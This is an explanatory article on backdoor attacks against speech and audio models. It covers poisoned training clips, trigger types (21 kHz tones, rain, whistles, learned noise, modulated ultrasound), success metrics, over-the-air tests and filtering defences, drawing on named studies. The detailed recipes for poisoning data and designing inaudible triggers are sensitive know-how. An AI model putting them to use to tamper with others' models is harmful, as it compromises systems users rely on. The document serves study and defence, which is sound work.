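# Backdoors in speech, audio, graph and time-series models

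## How a backdoor is planted, triggered and measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. The idea comes from image recognition. In 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images, so that the trained classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts their method, BadNets, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Researchers have since planted backdoors in models that process sound, graphs (nodes joined by links, such as accounts and the payments between them) or time series (such as sensor readings).

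### Planting the rule

Some speech classifiers receive one-second recordings and decide which command word the speaker said. Researchers often build them on Speech Commands, a public Google dataset of single words from thousands of volunteers. Its second version holds 105,829 clips, according to *End-to-end Keyword Spotting using Xception-1d* (2021). A common form of the task has ten words, which *Speech Recognition* (2018) lists as yes, no, up, down, left, right, on, off, stop and go. If an attacker wants such a classifier to answer "off" on demand, "off" is the target label.

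The attacker needs a trigger that ordinary clips lack. An additive trigger is a sound laid over the speech, such as a short beep. A transformation trigger changes the whole recording, for example with a pitch shift or an echo, without adding a separate sound. To poison the training data with a beep, the attacker takes a few dozen clips of words other than "off", lays the beep over each one, changes the labels to "off" and puts the clips back. Whoever trains the classifier then uses the usual method and code.

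The altered clips contain different words in different voices, but they all contain the beep, so the network can fit them easily by learning that a beep means "off". The thousands of untouched clips keep it accurate on recordings without the beep. After training, the network labels a recording of "left" correctly, but labels it "off" if the beep is added.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a speech model by altering a small fraction of its training clips. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) planted one in spoken-command classifiers, with an ultrasonic pulse as the trigger. In most of their experiments on convolutional networks, they altered at most 80 training clips, which was 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the thirty-word one. Their strongest triggers succeeded 100% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned.

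In mathematical terms, training on the poisoned dataset minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, f_θ(x) is its output on a clip x, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the output departs from the label. T inserts the trigger into a clip, and y_t is the target label. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective in essentially this form. The first sum is the ordinary training loss, and the second trains the backdoor. A victim who trains on poisoned data minimises both without knowing the second exists.

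An attacker who can only alter data influences the second sum through the clips, mainly through their number. An attacker who runs the training can increase its weight directly. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, repeated their altered recordings twelve times in the training mix, and in one experiment they multiplied the loss on the altered words by 50.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, add a third term for the chance of getting caught. Their attacker minimises

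$$R_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1 R_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda_2 R_{\text{detection}}$$

where the first two terms are error rates on clean and triggered examples, and the last is the share of triggered examples that a human or a machine can detect. The two λ are weights. With λ₂ at zero the attacker ignores concealment altogether, and the formula reduces to something like BadNets with its visible patch.

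### What the attacker can reach

What a successful attack shows depends on how much access the attacker had. The weakest attacker can only alter training data, for instance by contributing recordings to a crowdsourced collection. The victim chooses and trains the network, and could in principle clean the data first. A dishonest cloud service that trains models for customers has more power because it also controls the training procedure and can tune the trigger and the network together. The customer can only examine or repair the finished model. The most powerful attacker publishes a finished model. Users who download it can still inspect or retrain it, but users who only send it queries can only screen its inputs and outputs.

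Li and colleagues point out that an attack designed for less access also works with more. A high success rate from data poisoning alone is therefore a stronger result than the same rate from an attacker who controlled training. The terms "gray-box" and "white-box" can mislead because *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them for data-only attacks and attacks with control of training, respectively, whereas NIST uses them for how much the attacker knows about the system.

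Many practitioners use third-party models, which gives attackers a route to these levels of access. In the survey for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune third-party models, and only about a quarter said they use none. There is much less evidence of actual attacks. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and its documented cases are a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. None of them involved sound, and the evidence on audio backdoors comes from experiments.

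An attacker who cannot change labels can use clean-label poisoning, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels. The attacker typically adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class, and usually needs more of them than an attacker who can change labels.

### Counting successes

Four numbers describe most backdoor experiments, illustrated here with invented figures for the beep. The attacker altered 50 of the 10,000 clips in the training set. The tester runs 1,000 test clips of the nine words other than "off", each with and without the beep, and measures ordinary accuracy on a further 2,000 clean clips covering all ten words.

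| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 50 altered clips among 10,000 training clips | 0.5% |
| Attack success rate | 960 of 1,000 clips with the beep come out as "off" | 96% |
| False activation rate | 4 of the same 1,000 clips without the beep come out as "off" | 0.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 1,900 of 2,000 clean clips come out right | 95% |

The last two figures are hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison. A classifier with no backdoor also sometimes mistakes "up" for "off", and if it does so 3 times in 1,000, the backdoor has added one error. Clean accuracy needs the same comparison. On ten words, the small network of Koffas and colleagues scored 90.13% when they trained it on clean data and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. Their larger network, on thirty words, fell from 95.14% to 93.52%, with a spread of more than three points between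 runs. A user who checked only the accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the small network and little reason to suspect the larger one.

False activation gets less attention than it deserves. It matters most when the trigger occurs naturally, such as birdsong or a voice. Krčo and colleagues used one person's natural voice as the trigger and reported false activation alongside the success rate. On OpenAI's Whisper-medium, a speech-to-text model, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of that person's clips and 1.7% of clips from other people.

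The 1,000 triggered clips must not include any recordings of "off". If they did, and all ten words were equally common, a classifier with no backdoor would label nearly all of the 100 "off" clips as "off", and the tester would record an attack success rate of almost 10%. A weak trigger would also score too high. For example, a beep that works on half of the other 900 clips would score about 55% instead of 50%. The error shrinks as the true rate approaches 100%, because nearly all of the other clips are then labeled "off" too.

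Papers differ on whether the success rate includes recordings that already belong to the target class. *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacks models that identify a speaker from among 251 people, leaves out the target speaker's own recordings so that the rate reflects only predictions that the trigger caused. Koffas and colleagues computed their rates on the entire test set. Because their models distinguished thirty words, this changes the rate by about three points at most, and by close to nothing for their best triggers, but it is a reason not to compare low success rates across papers to the decimal.

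### From sound to numbers

Whether a network can learn a trigger also depends on how much of the sound reaches it. A microphone follows changes in air pressure, and a converter measures them many times a second. The list of measurements is the waveform, and the number taken per second is the sampling rate. Speech Commands uses a rate of 16,000 per second, or 16 kHz, so a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, in this case 8,000 Hz, which is enough to recognise words but rules out any trigger pitched higher.

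Some networks take the raw waveform as input, but many others use a picture of it, made by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and computing how much energy each window has at each frequency. The windows have to be short because speech keeps changing, though it is almost periodic over about 10 milliseconds, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. Koffas and colleagues used 25-millisecond windows and started a new one every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 98 windows for a one-second clip. A 20-millisecond beep overlaps four or five of them.

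Put side by side, the windows form a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. A common formula for it is

$$m = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with f in hertz. The step from 200 to 300 Hz covers about 119 mels, and the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz only about 15. To make a mel spectrogram, the program averages the energy within bands that become wider and farther apart as frequency rises; *Speech Recognition Course* illustrates this with 40 bands, the number that Koffas and colleagues also used. Fine detail at high frequencies largely disappears in the averaging, and a trigger that consists of such detail may disappear with it.

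Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, compress the spectrogram further. The program takes the logarithm of each band's energy and applies a second frequency transform across the bands of a single window. The first dozen or so coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which carries much of the difference between vowels. Koffas and colleagues fed their networks MFCCs, and the ultrasonic pulse still left enough of a trace in them for the networks to learn it. Speaker-recognition models go further and reduce a whole recording to a speaker embedding, a single vector that represents the voice.

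### Loudness and lost words

Two more measures come from audio engineering. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the added sound, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{added}}}$$

The strength of an additive trigger, a sound mixed into the speech, can be measured by the ratio of speech power to trigger power in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power, so a higher ratio means a weaker trigger. A weak trigger can still be audible, since a faint beep that a loud vowel would hide can be obvious in a pause. The ratio is of little use for a transformation trigger, which changes the speech itself and adds no separate sound to measure.

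Researchers also use decibel levels to describe background noise that competes with a trigger. When Xiong and colleagues added noise at 20 dB to their test recordings, the model's clean accuracy at identifying people fell from 98.9% to 81.7%, and at 5 dB to 45.8%. The backdoor still worked at 5 dB, with an attack success rate of 98.2%.

Word error rate applies to models that write out whole sentences. It is the number of words the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn of the kitchen lights please", there are two substitutions and one insertion over five spoken words, so the rate is 60%.

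Transcription error rate has two uses in this field. One is to check that a trigger leaves the words intelligible. When Xiong and colleagues had Whisper transcribe 1,000 recordings with and without their trigger, the trigger raised the error rate only from 6.48% to 6.73%. The other use is to replace clean accuracy when the attacked model is itself a transcriber. By this measure, the Whisper-medium backdoor of Krčo and colleagues looks easier to detect than its low false activation rate suggests. Fine-tuning raised the error rate on FLEURS, a benchmark they kept out of training, from 6.69% to 13.24%, so anyone who measured the model before and after would have noticed the change.

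### Noticing a trigger, and producing one

Whether a trigger is stealthy, as attack papers often claim, depends on who or what inspects the input. That may be a listener, someone looking at a plot, a statistical filter, or nobody at all, and a trigger that gets past one of these can fail against another. Xiong and colleagues compared seven attacks on the same recordings. The one that combined a pitch shift with a masked sound had the highest success rate in all six settings, never below 99.8%, but it also lowered the average automatic speech-quality score from 4.08 to 1.29. A filter set to reject low-quality recordings would therefore have stopped it.

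Whether a person notices the attack also depends on when they inspect the data. A listener can't hear an ultrasonic pulse, but during training they can also compare the words with the label and notice that a clip of "left" is marked "off", however well the trigger is hidden. The small number of altered clips protects the attacker. Someone who plays 100 clips at random from the invented training set has only about a 40% chance of hearing at least one of the 50 altered ones, and may well mistake it for an ordinary labelling error. Usually no one looks at the raw input to a graph model, which passes information between linked nodes, or to a time-series model, which forecasts the next values from a window of past ones.

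Triggers also differ in whether an attacker can produce them physically or only by editing a file. An attacker who uploads a recording to an online service can edit any part of it. To attack a voice assistant across a room, the attacker has to play or speak the trigger, and it must still work after passing through the air and the microphone. Some early audio triggers were unlikely to work this way. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) notes that a pattern added directly to a spectrogram is difficult to deliver once the model is in use. The paper instead uses everyday sounds as triggers, which need no editing. The same distinction applies outside audio. Adding a few nodes to a graph in a file is easy, but adding them to a payment network requires opening accounts and moving money.

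## Triggers above the range of human hearing

People hear almost nothing above 20 kHz, so a loudspeaker can play a 21 kHz tone in an occupied room without anyone noticing. Many microphones will pick up the tone, but whether a model receives it depends on how the audio is processed between the microphone and the network.

### What sampling keeps and loses

Under the sampling theorem, a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate. At 44.1 kHz, a common rate for music, the limit is 22.05 kHz, just high enough for a 21 kHz tone. At 16 kHz, the usual rate for speech recognition, the limit is 8 kHz, far too low for that tone.

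Sampling a tone above the limit does not make it vanish. If a converter samples a 21 kHz tone 16,000 times a second, sample number n is

$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{21000\,n}{16000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi n+2\pi\,\frac{5000\,n}{16000}\right)=\cos\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{5000\,n}{16000}\right)$$

because adding whole turns to an angle changes nothing. These are exactly the samples of a 5 kHz tone, and no later processing can tell the two apart. Engineers call this aliasing. They prevent it with an anti-aliasing filter, a low-pass filter that removes everything above half the sampling rate before the converter takes its measurements.

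*BackDoor* (Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury, 2017) reports that the converters in today's microphones run at 48 kHz, with filters that cut off at 24 kHz. Such a microphone would record a 21 kHz trigger tone. A speech application that needs 16 kHz audio must then reduce the sampling rate in software, and a well-written program filters the audio again first. A crude program that kept every third sample without filtering would turn the tone into a 5 kHz whistle. The trigger would then reach the model, and it would be audible in the 16 kHz recording even though people in the room had heard nothing.

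### A 21 kHz pulse in Speech Commands

Koffas and colleagues studied what an attacker gains when a speech system uses a high sampling rate, as some public speech-to-text services allow. Their trigger was a pure 21 kHz tone. The Speech Commands clips are sampled at 16 kHz, which is too low to represent that tone, so they converted every clip to 44.1 kHz. They also dropped clips shorter than a second, which left 21,312 clips for the ten-word task and 58,252 for the thirty-word task. The target label was "off" in the first task and "on" in the second.

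Converting a clip to a higher sample rate adds no new sound, so the band from 8 to 22 kHz stays nearly empty except for the trigger. If the 40 mel bands extend to 22 kHz, the mel formula puts ten of them wholly above 8 kHz, where clean clips have almost no energy. A clip recorded at 44.1 kHz would have hiss, room noise and the upper part of "s" sounds in those bands. The networks probably had an easier task than they would have with such recordings, though the experiment can't show how much easier.

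They trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the windows of a clip in order. The LSTM had an attention layer, which gives some windows more weight than others. The trigger lasted from 20 milliseconds to the full second. They placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the clip, or split it into five equal pieces spread over the clip. They ran each experiment 15 times.

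| Network | Trainable parameters | Poisoned clips | Best placement for a short trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 284,778 | 20–80 | Split into pieces; the middle was worst |
| Large convolutional | 5,975,882 | 20–80 | Split at 20 ms; for longer ones, slightly better at the beginning |
| LSTM | 180,569 | 40–160 | Split into pieces; of the unsplit ones, the end |

The attack success rate rose roughly in line with the trigger's length. Long triggers needed only 20 poisoned clips to work well on the convolutional networks, wherever they were placed in the clip. A 20-millisecond trigger in the middle of the clip needed about 200 poisoned clips. Since people can't hear the tone, an attacker has little reason to keep it short.

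Splitting the trigger helps because MFCC windows overlap. An unbroken 20-millisecond pulse touches four or five windows. Five 4-millisecond pieces touch about three windows each, or about fourteen in total, and several of the pieces fall outside the spoken word. Koffas and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the small network, saying that the attack worked better when the trigger affected more windows and did not overlap with speech. With short split triggers in less than 0.5% of the training data, the attack's success rate could exceed 99%.

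The LSTM resisted better. Even with twice as many poisoned clips (200) and a 20-millisecond trigger, its attention weights did not pick out the trigger. Koffas and colleagues conclude that the attention layer makes a network more robust. They may be right, but the LSTM is also the smallest of the three networks and differs from them in further ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

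At high volume, a listener could hear a faint click where the trigger tone began. An abrupt start spreads some of a tone's energy into audible frequencies, so fading the tone in gradually would probably reduce the click.

### The phone test

These results all come from adding the tone to audio files. To test the attack over the air, Koffas and colleagues put the small convolutional network, trained with 80 poisoned clips and a one-second trigger, into a speech-command app on a Huawei P9 Lite phone. They played the tone from a Lenovo laptop and from inexpensive Philips home-cinema speakers, with the phone right beside the source and at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They ran one set of trials in a silent room and another with someone speaking the nine non-target words while the tone played.

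The backdoor fired only in silence. With the home-cinema speakers, it succeeded more than 80% of the time at distances up to 1 metre and less often at 1.5 metres. With the laptop, the success rate was high only when the phone was right beside it. At every position, the tone reached the phone more weakly than a normal voice and could not override a spoken word. But the rate improved when the user spoke softly or held the phone farther from the mouth, so loudness seems to have been the main obstacle.

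The test in the room showed that an attacker near a quiet phone could make it register one chosen command without anyone hearing, which could do harm if the command unlocked or started something. Changing a spoken command, such as "left" to "off", worked only in audio files. The paper's abstract claims more than this. It says that an adversary could manipulate the app's output by playing the inaudible trigger over the air, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the trigger can change a command as someone speaks it. Koffas and colleagues expect stronger equipment to do better, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

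Later studies have made it less clear what this attack is. Wang and colleagues describe it as a sine-tone trigger and group it with triggers that listeners can often perceive. That description suits a tone low enough for a file sampled at 16 kHz, but not a 21 kHz tone. Many speech datasets use 16 kHz sampling, and no clip at that rate can contain ultrasound. To reproduce the attack on such clips, a researcher has to convert them to a higher rate or choose a lower tone. A program that computes a "21 kHz" sine wave at 16,000 samples per second produces a 5 kHz tone instead, because generating samples from a formula involves no anti-aliasing filter. Readers therefore need the sampling rate to interpret a success rate for an "ultrasonic" trigger or a defence's detection rate against one.

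### Ultrasound that becomes audible inside the microphone

A second method gets around the sampling limit. Koffas and colleagues deliberately left it out of their experiments. It relies on a flaw in microphones, whose output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound. At frequencies above about 25 kHz, Roy and colleagues model the output as

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx A_1 S + A_2 S^2$$

where S is the incoming sound and the squared term comes from the diaphragm and the amplifier. Suppose an attacker takes an audible signal m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, so that S = (1 + m(t)) cos ωt. Squaring this gives

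$$S^2=\tfrac12\big(1+m(t)\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos 2\omega t$$

The microphone's low-pass filter removes everything near the carrier frequency and near twice that frequency. Expanding what is left gives

$$A_2\left(\tfrac12+m(t)+\tfrac12\,m(t)^2\right)$$

The first term is a constant, which makes no sound. The second is the attacker's signal, now at audible frequencies, and the third is distortion. Without the 1 in the original signal, squaring would leave only the distortion term, and a pure tone would come back at twice its frequency, as Roy and colleagues worked out.

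In the simplest case, two steady tones arrive together, and the squared term contains a tone at the difference between their frequencies, which the microphone records like any other sound. Roy and colleagues played tones of 45 and 50 kHz to an iPhone, a Samsung phone, a smartwatch, a camera, a laptop and a pair of hearing aids, and each device recorded a clear tone at 5 kHz. Sampling at 16 kHz would not remove the 5 kHz tone, because it is below 8 kHz when it reaches the converter.

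Loudspeakers have the same flaw. A single speaker playing the modulated carrier also produces some of m(t) as audible sound, and raising the power increases both the range and this leakage. Roy and colleagues avoided this by splitting the signal between two speakers and varying the carrier's frequency instead of its strength. Seven people listened to 100 sounds from the system and heard none of them. The system, called BackDoor, was designed to send data and jam recordings and does not involve poisoned models.

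The same physics could deliver a trigger to a backdoored model without bystanders hearing it. But the microphone records the trigger as an audible sound, and the model has to learn it in that form, so people who play the poisoned training clips could notice it more easily than the 21 kHz pulse.

Distortion limits what an attacker can send this way. Li, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, first tried to send a victim's recorded voice on a 25 kHz carrier to phones 30 centimetres away. They used 30 sentences from each of six speakers and scored the recordings with four speaker-recognition models, which rate how similar two voices are. The average similarity to the real voice was between 0.24 and 0.32, below every model's threshold for acceptance. The same sentences from an ordinary loudspeaker scored between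 0.69 and 0.77 and passed. The squared term had concentrated energy below 50 Hz and mixed the voice's frequencies together, which altered its pitch. Repeated transmissions of the same sentence also differed noticeably.

Tuner, the attack by Li, Ze and colleagues, therefore sends a small set of pure tones, which survive the distortion better than a voice does. Unlike in the other attacks in this section, the attacker plays the ultrasound while a user enrols their voice. The tones contaminate the stored voiceprint so that it later matches both the user and the attacker, and the network is left unaltered. The researchers report success on seven speaker models, but the attacker needs an ultrasonic transmitter within range during enrolment.

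Ordinary devices can produce frequencies just above human hearing, as the laptop in the phone test did. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu used the victim's loudspeaker to attack the victim's microphone. They sent commands to a normal voice system, so the attack didn't require poisoning its training data.

### Too faint to hear

A trigger can also be inaudible because it is quiet. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, built one between 0 and 8 kHz, where any speaker can play it and any speech model can receive it. Their paper uses "frequency" in an unusual sense. They treat the spectrogram as an image and apply a second Fourier transform, which breaks it into ripples of different widths across time and pitch.

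To choose the ripples, they train a model of their own, add each ripple separately to its input spectrograms, and keep roughly the 5% that change its output most. They give these ripples a small magnitude, convert the result back into sound and turn it down until they judge it inaudible. The poisoned clips contain this sound at random starting points, so that the attacker can later play it on a loop without timing it to the victim's speech.

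With 5% of the training clips poisoned, the trigger worked in at least 98.2% of tests on audio files, across six models for recognising words or speakers. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points. Over the air, success depended on how the trigger and the speech were combined. When Zhang and colleagues mixed them in a file and played it from one loudspeaker, the attack worked 80.5% to 90.5% of the time at 1 to 2 metres. When three people spoke the words live while a loudspeaker played the trigger, it worked 65.5% to 72% of the time, or 73% to 76% if the attacker also controlled training. The abstract gives 81% for physical attacks, which none of the live-speech tests reached.

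This is still a better result than the 21 kHz pulse achieved, because the trigger changed the model's response to words that people were speaking at the time. Part of the explanation is that Zhang and colleagues added simulated echoes to the trigger during poisoning. Without them, the live success rate was only 35% to 41%. The live tests were small, though, with three speakers in one office, and they used a simple network that recognised only about 73% of clean words.

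The claim that nobody can hear the trigger rests on a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the trigger with the room's background noise, not the speech with the trigger. The reported ratio for the data-poisoning attack is −3.54 dB, which means the trigger had about 44% of the noise's power. This does not settle whether a person would notice it, because noise hides a sound mainly when the two share the same frequencies. A listener can pick out a whistle that has less total power than the hum of an air conditioner. The attack is designed to keep the trigger below the noise at every frequency, but a ratio of total powers can't confirm that it does. A listening test would be more convincing evidence that people can't hear the trigger.

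### Filtering and what it costs

The obvious defence against a 21 kHz trigger is a low-pass filter, or a lower sampling rate with proper filtering. Applying either to the training data removes the tone before the model can learn it, so the poisoned clips become a few dozen mislabelled recordings. Applying either when the model is in use leaves the backdoor in place but stops the tone from reaching the model. Koffas and colleagues discuss filtering without testing it, but a filter that works properly would almost certainly stop the attack.

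Filtering out high frequencies does little harm to speech-command recognition, because 16 kHz audio already holds what the model needs. Koffas and colleagues point out, however, that music-genre classifiers use high frequencies, so a filter built into the hardware could harm other applications on the same device. A software filter avoids that but adds computation, which may matter on a device with strict time limits.

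The phone in Koffas and colleagues' test recorded an ultrasonic pulse and responded to it, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that such pulses can't be deployed physically because they don't pass through low-pass filters. Their objection does hold for any system that properly downsamples its audio to 16 kHz, which probably includes most speech recognition systems.

Filtering by frequency does not stop the faint trigger, which lies in the same band as speech. Zhang and colleagues tried two other simple treatments. Reducing the audio from 16 bits per sample to 8 left the attack success rate at 98%, and a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours, left it at 96.7% or higher.

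A digital filter also acts too late to stop modulated ultrasound, because the diaphragm and amplifier have already turned it into ordinary sound. A defence has to act earlier or look for side effects. Li, Ze and colleagues suggest actively cancelling the ultrasonic carrier, which would require extra hardware near the microphone. The surplus energy below 50 Hz might also reveal the attack, although an attacker who knew about this check could shape the signal to reduce that energy.

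## Everyday sounds and short noises as triggers

A trigger can be audible as long as it doesn't make listeners suspicious. A brief noise can pass for interference, and birdsong for ordinary background sound. Low-pass filtering doesn't remove these sounds because they share the frequency range of speech.

### Noise, rain and whistles

The earliest audio triggers were meaningless noises. In 2018, Liu and colleagues mixed background noise into recordings and retrained a speech recogniser to answer with a word of their choice. Xin, Lyu and Ma, in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, added random noise to 5% of their training clips. The noise then triggered the backdoor in 100% of tests on a convolutional network and 99.98% on an LSTM. They object that an attacker who plays strange noises near a voice assistant may get caught.

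They therefore tried recordings of rain, a whistle and a bird call. They assumed an attacker who can alter a small share of the training data but knows nothing about the model. On ten words from Speech Commands, with 5% of clips poisoned and the trigger running for the whole second, attacks using the three sounds succeeded between 96.13% and 99.97% of the time. Accuracy on clean clips fell by at most 2.2 points.

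Rain also worked as a trigger when it was short or quiet. A tenth of a second of rain gave a success rate above 90%, and rain at a tenth of its full amplitude (20 dB weaker) still exceeded 85%. Without changing any labels, the attacker needed about 1,000 poisoned clips to pass 90% on the convolutional network, and more on the LSTM. Those 1,000 clips are 5% of the data, but about half of the target word's clips if the ten words are equally common.

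Xin and colleagues also tested a 21 kHz tone. It succeeded at most 14.58% of the time on the spoken words, but 99.79% of the time on a second dataset, which contains sounds of people eating. They attribute the low success on speech to the 16 kHz sampling rate of those clips, which would be too low to capture the tone. Elsewhere the paper gives 44.1 kHz for the speech and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but these two figures are probably swapped.

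They argue that the trigger is stealthy because people ignore ordinary sounds, but they ran no listening test. *A Backdoor Approach with Inverted Labels Using Dirty Label-Flipping Attacks* (2024) similarly uses clapping as its trigger.

### When the attacker can't choose the moment

Xin and colleagues' program always added the trigger starting at the first sample of the clip. An attacker playing the sound in a room can't time it that precisely, because the victim starts speaking at an unknown moment and the app cuts the incoming audio into clips on its own schedule. A half-second trigger may therefore land before, during or after the word. If the trigger was always at the start of the clip in training, the network may respond to it only there.

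The remedy is to vary the position while designing the trigger and poisoning the data. Let A(x, δ, τ) be the clip x with the trigger δ added from sample τ onwards. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises the average loss on the target label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,\tau)),\,y_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every sample } i$$

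The average runs over random utterances x and random offsets τ, and the limit ε keeps the trigger quiet. A half-second trigger fits into a one-second clip at 16 kHz in 8,001 positions, too many to try for every clip. The program instead picks one offset at random, adds the trigger there, computes how each trigger sample affects the loss, and adjusts the samples slightly. After many passes, the trigger works reasonably well at any position. The usual version assumes the whole trigger fits inside the clip, but a sound played in a room may be cut off at the clip's edge.

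Some networks need less of this preparation because of the way they combine information over time. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters all along the clip, so a later trigger produces the same response at a later step. Write h_c(t) for the response of filter c at step t. A fully connected layer placed after the filters gives each step its own weight, and weights learned for a trigger at the beginning do little for one at the end. Global average pooling replaces those separate weights with a plain average over the T steps:

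$$\bar h_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_c(t)$$

Global average pooling ignores the order of time steps, so the trigger contributes roughly the same amount wherever it occurs. The amount varies somewhat because the trigger overlaps different speech at each position. The backdoor can therefore activate at positions that never appeared in the poisoned clips, without the attacker poisoning more data to cover them. Averaging also dilutes short sounds. A beep that affects 5 of 98 steps moves the average by only about a twentieth of its effect on those steps. An attacker who only supplies data also can't be sure the victim's network uses global average pooling.

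### Learned triggers

As Lan, Wang and colleagues note in *FlowMur* (2023), Shi and colleagues (2022) built the first audio trigger designed to work at any position in a recording. Shi and colleagues optimised the trigger and the model's weights together, placing the trigger at random positions, so the attacker must control the training and the whole dataset. Krčo and colleagues report that the triggers last less than a second and imitate sounds such as birdsong and footsteps.

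Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, reran Shi and colleagues' attack with 1% of the training clips poisoned. It succeeded between 92.12% and 98.34% of the time across four networks and two sets of words. Ten people also listened to five triggered clips from each attack in the comparison. They judged every clean clip natural, but none of the clips from this attack. The test was tiny, and Cai and colleagues were promoting attacks of their own, but the unanimous result is hard to dismiss. Lan and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues had not run a listening test.

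The attacker in *FlowMur* has much less access. They can alter recordings of the target word, which keep their correct labels, but they cannot see the other training clips or the victim's network. They need a model and some speech to optimise a trigger, so they collect recordings of other words and train a surrogate model. In the main experiment, the victim's dataset had ten words from Speech Commands and the attacker had the other 25. The surrogate was a smaller convolutional network than the victim's.

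The resulting trigger is half a second of noise. The attacker adds it at random positions in 70% of the target word's clips, scaling it for each clip to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. If the words are equally common, this poisons about 7% of the training set. The attack succeeded 99.83% of the time on Speech Commands and 98.29% on a set of Persian football terms, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

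Lan and colleagues also tested a whistle as the trigger. On Speech Commands, it succeeded 36.17% of the time when it was at the same position in every poisoned clip and 56.65% when its position varied. Varying the position in training therefore helped, but replacing the whistle with learned noise helped more. The whistle had worked far better for Xin and colleagues, who could change labels and play it for the clip's full second. It also beat Lan and colleagues' learned noise when both lasted only a tenth of a second. Their explanation is that a shorter trigger has to work at more positions, while even a very short whistle stays distinctive.

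Some of *FlowMur*'s success may not come from the backdoor. The attacker optimises the noise until it pushes a clean surrogate model towards the target word, and the same noise might push a clean victim model that way too. Lan and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the target word's clips from 10% to 100%. A run at 0% would have measured how much the noise achieves without a backdoor.

*DriNet* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into triggers, so the trigger can differ from clip to clip. The attacker trains the generator together with the victim model, and so must again control training. *DriNet* builds on work such as *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), which criticised earlier attacks for their fixed triggers. In that paper, "dynamic" describes a trigger that changes, whereas Lan and colleagues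 use the word for a trigger that works at any position.

With the generator, poisoning 1% of AudioMNIST, a dataset of spoken digits, gave success rates of 85% to 98%. On the digits in Speech Commands, even 10% gave only 47% to 71%. Poisoning half of the data raised that to between 81% and 90%, but clean accuracy fell to between 78% and 86%, from at least 93% with 3% poisoned. In four direct comparisons with BadNets, each method had the higher success rate twice, although Ye and colleagues claim that theirs is superior. The better argument for their method is that it evaded Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. They report no listening test and no test through a loudspeaker.

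### What listeners noticed

In the most informative listening test of these attacks, Lan and colleagues explained backdoors to 20 volunteers and then asked them to mark clips as clean, suspicious or unsure. Each volunteer heard two sets of 100 clips. In each set, 70 clips had no trigger, and the other 30 were split into three groups of ten that differed in trigger or loudness.

| Clips | Judged clean |
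|---|---|
| No trigger | 78.4% |
| Learned noise, speech 40 dB stronger | 72% |
| Learned noise, speech 30 dB stronger | 68% |
| Learned noise, speech 20 dB stronger | 32% |
| Whistle, fixed position | 19.5% |
| Whistle, varying position | 18% |

The success rate began to fall when the noise was more than 30 dB quieter than the speech, so the attacker has a narrow range to work in. Lan and colleagues' claim that the noise is imperceptible at 30 dB seems too strong, because listeners accepted those clips about ten percentage points less often than clean ones, which suggests that some listeners heard something.

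The whistle did worst, although it was the everyday sound. Nearly half of the answers about it were "unsure". Lan and colleagues suspect that listeners noticed the repetition, which is plausible because 20 of the 100 clips in that set had a whistle. Someone checking a dataset also hears many recordings in a row, and may notice a repeated whistle that would be unremarkable in a single recording.

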